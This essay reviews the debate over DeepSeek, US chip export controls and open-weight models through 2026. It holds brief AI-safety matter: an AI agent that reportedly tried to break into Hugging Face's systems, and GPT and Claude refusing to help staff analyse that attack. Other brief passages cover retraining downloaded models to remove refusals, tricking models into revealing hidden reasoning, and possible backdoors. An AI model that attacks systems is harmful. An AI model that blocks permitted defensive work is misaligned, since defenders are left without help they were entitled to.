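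The test would have to distinguish deliberate copying from the accidental copying through web pages that DeepSeek had described. Companies can also make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, although Amodei noted that users could sometimes trick a model into revealing it. Brundage expected companies to adapt in such ways.

Theft is a more serious problem for Amodei's argument. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, objected that China and others could steal the first models smarter than humans almost at once. It also offered a reply similar to Brundage's, that the thieves would probably lack the chips to run enough copies. Amodei told Schneider that keeping state spies out for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. He added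 that running a stolen model is fairly easy, but developing the next one from it is much harder.

### Can efficiency replace chips?

The best later evidence comes from Amodei's own company, Anthropic, and some of it counts against his argument. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

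A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 30 times as much compute as V3's pretraining, but it doesn't require millions of chips. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 20,000 of them could finish it in about 170 days. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had that many H800s and H100s combined. Amodei seems to have overestimated how many chips a single training run for a leading model would need.

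Kaplan nevertheless called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find better algorithms because they have to test many ideas, most of which fail. The participants in the January meeting estimated that followers needed about a tenth of the computing power that pioneers did. A company with few chips may therefore stay close behind the leaders by using methods the leaders have already tested, but be unable to overtake them. Brundage stressed that companies also need chips to serve their users.

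Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, had told Congress that he saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the idea that developing and serving strong models no longer took huge numbers of advanced chips. Kaplan's figures weaken Allen's point about developing models, at least for the final training run, but don't affect his point about serving them.

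### Did the controls hold?

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, as Amodei had recommended, but reversed the decision in July. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. This was close to the bargain Schneider had feared, except that it involved industrial materials rather than soybeans. It also bore out Xu's view that the strategy mattered more than the tactic.

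In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cited an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a larger case, in which three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Neither figure counts actual deliveries. Amodei attacked the policy in January 2026, and IBTimes UK reported him as saying that even chips a generation old were competitive with what China could make.

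Smuggling also seems to have grown beyond the scale Amodei had expected. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). According to a headline in The Information, a technology news site, a former Megaspeed executive's connections made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China. If those sales evaded the controls, this single channel came close to the $10 billion that Amodei had thought would be hard to hide.

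The largest gap was renting, which Villasenor had pointed out. In 2026, Chinese companies were using foreign data centres with the computing power of about a million H100s, and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Russian site ServerNews reported these figures in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. Schneider had asked Amodei about renting in February 2025. Amodei was less worried about it than about sales, because the United States could cut off access at any moment, but he wanted it stopped before it mattered. He pointed to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued the month before to limit such arrangements, but the government never enforced it.

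A replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals 750 to 1,000 H100s, depending on the version, or less than half the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

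The same rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It exempts American companies there if the exporter files reports, and also exempts commercial recommendation systems.

Amodei was therefore right that the United States could withdraw rented chips but not chips it had sold. But it acted only near the end of the first of the two years he considered critical, and Chinese companies keep the models they trained before then.

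### Huawei in 2026

Huawei has not caught up with Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and thought it unlikely to close the gap by 2030. In 2026, Huawei mainly lacked high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

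Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts it at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of more than a million H100s. In 2026, Chinese companies rented foreign capacity equivalent to about twelve Horingers.

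The American officials who approved H200 sales concluded that Huawei could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, up from an estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, according to a press account quoted by Brussels Report. They were also impressed that Huawei's CloudMatrix system matched a leading Nvidia system, although it used 384 chips to do the work of 72. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that the officials allowed the sales partly because they greatly overestimated Huawei.

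Nvidia was right that the bans would create demand for Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek is a good example. As of January 2025, DeepSeek had done little with them. According to SemiAnalysis, using them later that year delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and the company still ran most of its services on Western hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reports that by December 2026, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for the V4.1 Flash model.

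Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for these chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they could get them. Some developers have trained models without Western chips. Meituan, a Chinese company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to check.

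AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* found that restrictions on chip-making tools had significantly slowed the growth of China's chip industry. These restrictions are separate from the ban on selling finished chips, and they weaken Nvidia's argument because Huawei can't simply expand production to meet the orders Nvidia loses.

### Time for safety

Amodei's two-year lead has not appeared. In late November 2026, the commentator Michael Parekh estimated that the American lead had grown from between three and six months to nine, in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026). He linked the change to the United States and its AI companies acting against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. If American developers spent six months of that lead on safety, as Amodei had proposed, they would have three months left.

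Export controls can create time for safety work without ensuring that anyone does it. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), justified the November rule on grounds of national security and American leadership, and didn't mention making AI safer in its announcement. Amodei had assumed that legislators would be more willing to regulate AI once they no longer feared that China would overtake the United States, but with a lead of nine months, they still have reason to fear it.

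## Whether it mattered that the weights were open

The guests disagreed about how much it mattered that DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and about whether it would keep doing so.

### Why DeepSeek gave its models away

On ChinaTalk, Xu described DeepSeek as more like a university laboratory than a start-up. Liang's hedge fund paid for the research. He had also tried to raise venture capital, but Chinese investors did not want to fund such a distant goal. With nobody demanding a return, he could publish as much as he liked.

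Schneider counted about 150 engineers at DeepSeek, roughly the size of OpenAI in 2020. He quoted a headhunter who said DeepSeek wanted people with three to five years' experience at most and turned down anyone with more than eight. The engineers had no performance targets, and teams didn't compete with one another. Xu thought the main benefit was speed, because someone with an idea in the middle of the night didn't have to wait two weeks for chips to test it. China's chipmakers, by contrast, had hired veterans from Taiwan and South Korea. Xu thought this made sense for an industry trying to match existing technology, whereas nobody yet knew how to build AGI.

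Xu thought another motive was what he called *kaiyuan qinghuai*, roughly a passion for open source. Chinese engineers had long relied on Western open-source software, and from about 2018 many of them wanted to write software the West would use. They answered questions and fixed bugs for free, and were thrilled when a Silicon Valley company adopted their code, because they were used to hearing that China only copied or stole. Openness also helped recruitment, since many engineers will accept lower pay to work on things they can share.

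Lambert heard more practical reasons when he toured Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. He told AI Proem that ideology didn't seem especially important. Chinese companies can sign few contracts with American businesses, he said, so publishing weights is their only way to influence the most valuable market. Moonshot, a Beijing company, gained credibility when Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, adopted one of its Kimi models, whether or not Moonshot got paid. Lambert added in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects that May, that outside developers' feedback helped companies improve their models. He didn't think the laboratories would publish everything on principle.

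DeepSeek was the one major laboratory Lambert's group couldn't get into, so his account doesn't refute Xu's. But the two accounts lead to different predictions. If Chinese openness had depended on one rich idealist, it could have ended with him. Companies that publish to win customers have a reason to keep publishing, whatever DeepSeek does.

Xu had warned against generalising from DeepSeek, yet its reliance on young staff turned out to be common. *ChinAI Mood* (2026), an account of the same tour in Xu's newsletter Interconnected, reports that interns in their mid-twenties, most of them from Chinese universities, did much of the work at China's leading laboratories. Lambert thought students did well because they absorbed new methods quickly and didn't mind unglamorous work. He thought these traits helped in catching up with a known target, the task for which Xu had expected experience to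 matter most.

Lambert also found no hint that China's top leaders were influencing technical decisions, though the visitors had few ways to check such things. Communications staff sat in on meetings, and another visitor on the trip warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were doing their best to make a good impression.

Xu had guessed that DeepSeek could keep its unusual structure for at least another year or two. In May 2026, about 16 months later, Lambert said the company was raising money, though he didn't know what for.

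### Where the censorship sits

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued on Joe Rogan's podcast that if the whole world was going to use one open model, it should be American. He said DeepSeek's model would not criticise Xi Jinping and would deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre had happened. Schneider thought the worry was overblown because almost nobody asks a chatbot about such things.

Xu told ChinaTalk that a model he had downloaded to his laptop behaved very differently from the chatbot on DeepSeek's website. He concluded that most of the censorship happened in the hosted service, although some was in the model. Perplexity, an American search company, was already running R1 on US servers and promising users no censorship.

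Xu's test was informal, and he gave no list of questions or count of refusals. The full R1 is far too large for a laptop, so he was presumably using one of the small distilled versions, which may answer differently. His result supports the narrower point that a company can avoid DeepSeek's filters by hosting the model itself, but it can't show that the weights contain no censorship.

Brundage raised the possibility that governments had hidden backdoors in open models, and thought nobody had investigated this enough. In February 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* that there was "absolutely no evidence" of this so far, but that the Chinese government could easily demand a backdoor. Fear of backdoors alone kept customers away. Back on ChinaTalk that May, he said medium-sized companies were refusing to run Chinese models on their own servers, sometimes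 because an IT officer had forbidden it.

### Amodei and Xu on the business effects

Amodei told ChinaTalk that openness was mostly "a red herring". He said he would have written nearly the same essay if DeepSeek had not released the weights, because the important news was that a Chinese company had made a strong model. In Anthropic's experience, he said, strength accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of how much a rival model mattered, and customers showed little sign of preferring open weights for their own sake. He added that whoever hosts an open model has to run it on expensive chips and will charge a margin, as Anthropic does.

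Xu thought openness mattered because it made AI cheap. A large company wanting to summarise customer calls or search its own documents would probably find OpenAI's prices too high. The company could now run R1 through a cloud provider instead, and Microsoft had already added the model to Azure. Xu expected open models to erode OpenAI and Anthropic's advantage.

Lambert's February essay gave Amodei some support. Most people used R1 through Perplexity or another hosted service, and few developers were using the open weights to adapt the model or keep their data private. But Perplexity and Microsoft could offer R1 only because DeepSeek had published its weights. Open weights let many companies sell the same model, and competition between them pushes down the margin Amodei treated as unavoidable.

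Xu's claim was premature as a description of R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They thought GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were different because these models could do much of the programming work that had made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's paid API had handled in late March. Investors had begun to worry about the profit margins of companies with closed models.

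Amodei and Xu were both partly right. Open models became a commercial threat only once they were strong, as Amodei's argument implied, and openness then gave them the price advantage Xu had described. But closed companies had not collapsed; Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

Amodei also predicted that companies that start out publishing weights would often stop when they needed a profit. That fits Meta. Xu had said R1 vindicated Meta's openness, but by May 2026 Lambert was saying that Zuckerberg had made the ideological case for open models and then stopped releasing them. Most of the Chinese companies have so far kept releasing theirs.

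### The bioweapons test

Amodei took openness more seriously as a security question than the phrase "red herring" suggests. He told ChinaTalk that he didn't want China to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or because someone published it. He thought a weak model was harmless either way, so openness didn't matter yet but would matter a great deal once models were dangerous.

Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He didn't say which DeepSeek model this was, what Anthropic had asked or how the model had scored. He also didn't say whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's own service or the downloaded weights, which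 matters because a service can have filters that the weights lack.

Amodei described a model that didn't refuse, but that doesn't establish that its answers were accurate enough to help anyone build a weapon. He didn't think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He urged DeepSeek to take the risk seriously and said he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

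Better refusals would only partly solve the problem for an open model, because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove them. Refusals can also hinder people defending themselves against attacks. In July 2026 Florian Brand, who covers open models with Lambert, described a case at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. An AI agent had tried to break into its systems. When staff tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM instead. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand took this as an argument against banning Chinese models in the United States, since attackers elsewhere would still have them.

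### Would governments allow it to continue?

Brundage called himself an "open-source moderate". He told Schneider that DeepSeek had made a firmer commitment to openness than Meta, but he didn't expect it to last. He thought both DeepSeek's employees and the Chinese government would start to question it as models improved.

He wanted the US government involved in such decisions too. For example, he didn't think someone like Zuckerberg alone should decide whether to publish a small but highly capable model, with 10 billion parameters, that could be useful to the armed forces of China, Russia or North Korea. But he thought that ending open releases altogether would be a mistake, and that society might one day be well enough defended against cyber attacks and engineered pandemics to allow much more.

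Chinese regulators mainly tested whether a model gave acceptable answers on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Schneider said a model could pass and still help somebody "turn off the lights in a city", and he predicted that no government, including Beijing, would tolerate that for long. Xu was less sure. The Chinese government had so far treated open source as a means of influence abroad, and its foreign minister had promoted open AI at the United Nations as a way to help poorer countries.

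Chinese companies kept publishing open models for almost two years. In a November 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert noted that some had started building them only after DeepSeek's success and had come close to the best open models in about six months. By summer 2026, the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi were publishing models alongside Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. ByteDance was the main exception and kept its best model closed. DeepSeek released V4, and in December 2026 it published the code it uses to run models on Huawei chips. Brundage had doubted DeepSeek's commitment, but so far it has kept publishing.

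However, Beijing has started to prepare limits. In July 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Days later, Xi called for encouraging open source in a speech in Shanghai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi had also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and judged that the government had not decided how to balance the two. In October, the government proposed new export controls on AI. A commentator in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) thought Beijing was showing that it could cut off the supply of models, but was not yet doing so.

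Schneider was therefore right about the direction, but early, and only partly right about the motive. He had expected Beijing to worry about what people inside China could do with uncontrolled models, while the July talks were about keeping valuable technology from foreigners. The officials were reacting in part to strong American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

### Lambert's case for American open models

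Lambert thought open models would exist whatever the United States did, so the question was who would make them. In his February 2025 essay, he opposed proposals to block foreign downloads or make sharing weights punishable by prison. He expected that other countries would release open models instead, and that America's allies would build on them. He thought it would be easier to help Western laboratories make better open models than to stop companies from using Chinese ones.

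Like Brundage, Lambert argued that controls should target chips because running a powerful model costs so much. He estimated that OpenAI's Deep Research tool used about $1 of computing on a question that took ten minutes. At $2 an hour per chip, that means three chips working throughout for one person (Lambert wrote six). The argument works for armies and economies but is weaker against the danger Amodei was testing for, where one person might need only a few good answers. Lambert accepted that weights alone might someday be enough to cause serious harm, and said evidence of measurable damage would justify limits.

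By Lambert's May 2025 appearance on ChinaTalk, the American position looked worse. Chinese models were stronger than American open ones and had more permissive licences. Meta's Llama 4 had flopped, which he blamed on internal politics. Meta had perhaps 1,000 people working on its models, he said, against about 300 at OpenAI, and it had advertised a test result from a version it never released. The Allen Institute's models were about a generation behind Llama. R1 had changed little for companies unwilling to use Chinese models.

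Lambert began to campaign for public money. In a March 2025 submission, his employer, Ai2 (2025), asked the White House to fund an open AI ecosystem. That July, according to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), he argued that the government could pay for one at a fraction of what the big companies spent, and said Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Llama as researchers' usual starting point. He also started The ATOM Project, which calls for several well-equipped American laboratories devoted to open models. Ai2 would be an obvious candidate for such funding, so Lambert had an interest in the outcome, as Amodei did on the other side.

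### How far behind open models are

Lambert, a self-described "open-models doomer", had never expected open models to win. He thought rising training costs would leave them further and further behind, but in July 2026 he admitted to Brand that the gap seemed to be shrinking.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September, long enough for closed models to progress to tasks about 1.7 times as long. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. The lag is longer in cyber security, the subject of Schneider's warning. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's tests, scored about as well as the best closed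 models had half a year earlier.

American companies now restrict access to some of their strongest models for security work and biology. If the current gaps between closed and open models persist, anyone may be able to download models with comparable abilities within months, so defenders would have only a little time to prepare.

The United States has more open models than it did in early 2025. Nvidia and Google publish theirs regularly, and newer companies such as Arcee, Poolside and Thinking Machines have joined them. In July 2026 Lambert guessed that an American company would be among the top six open developers by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or the start-up Reflection. On Raschka's measure, the best American open model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

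Few of these models are open in the fuller sense Lambert wants. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. The Allen Institute tried to provide what the others leave out with Olmo 3, which Interconnects announced in November 2025 as a "truly open" family of reasoning models.
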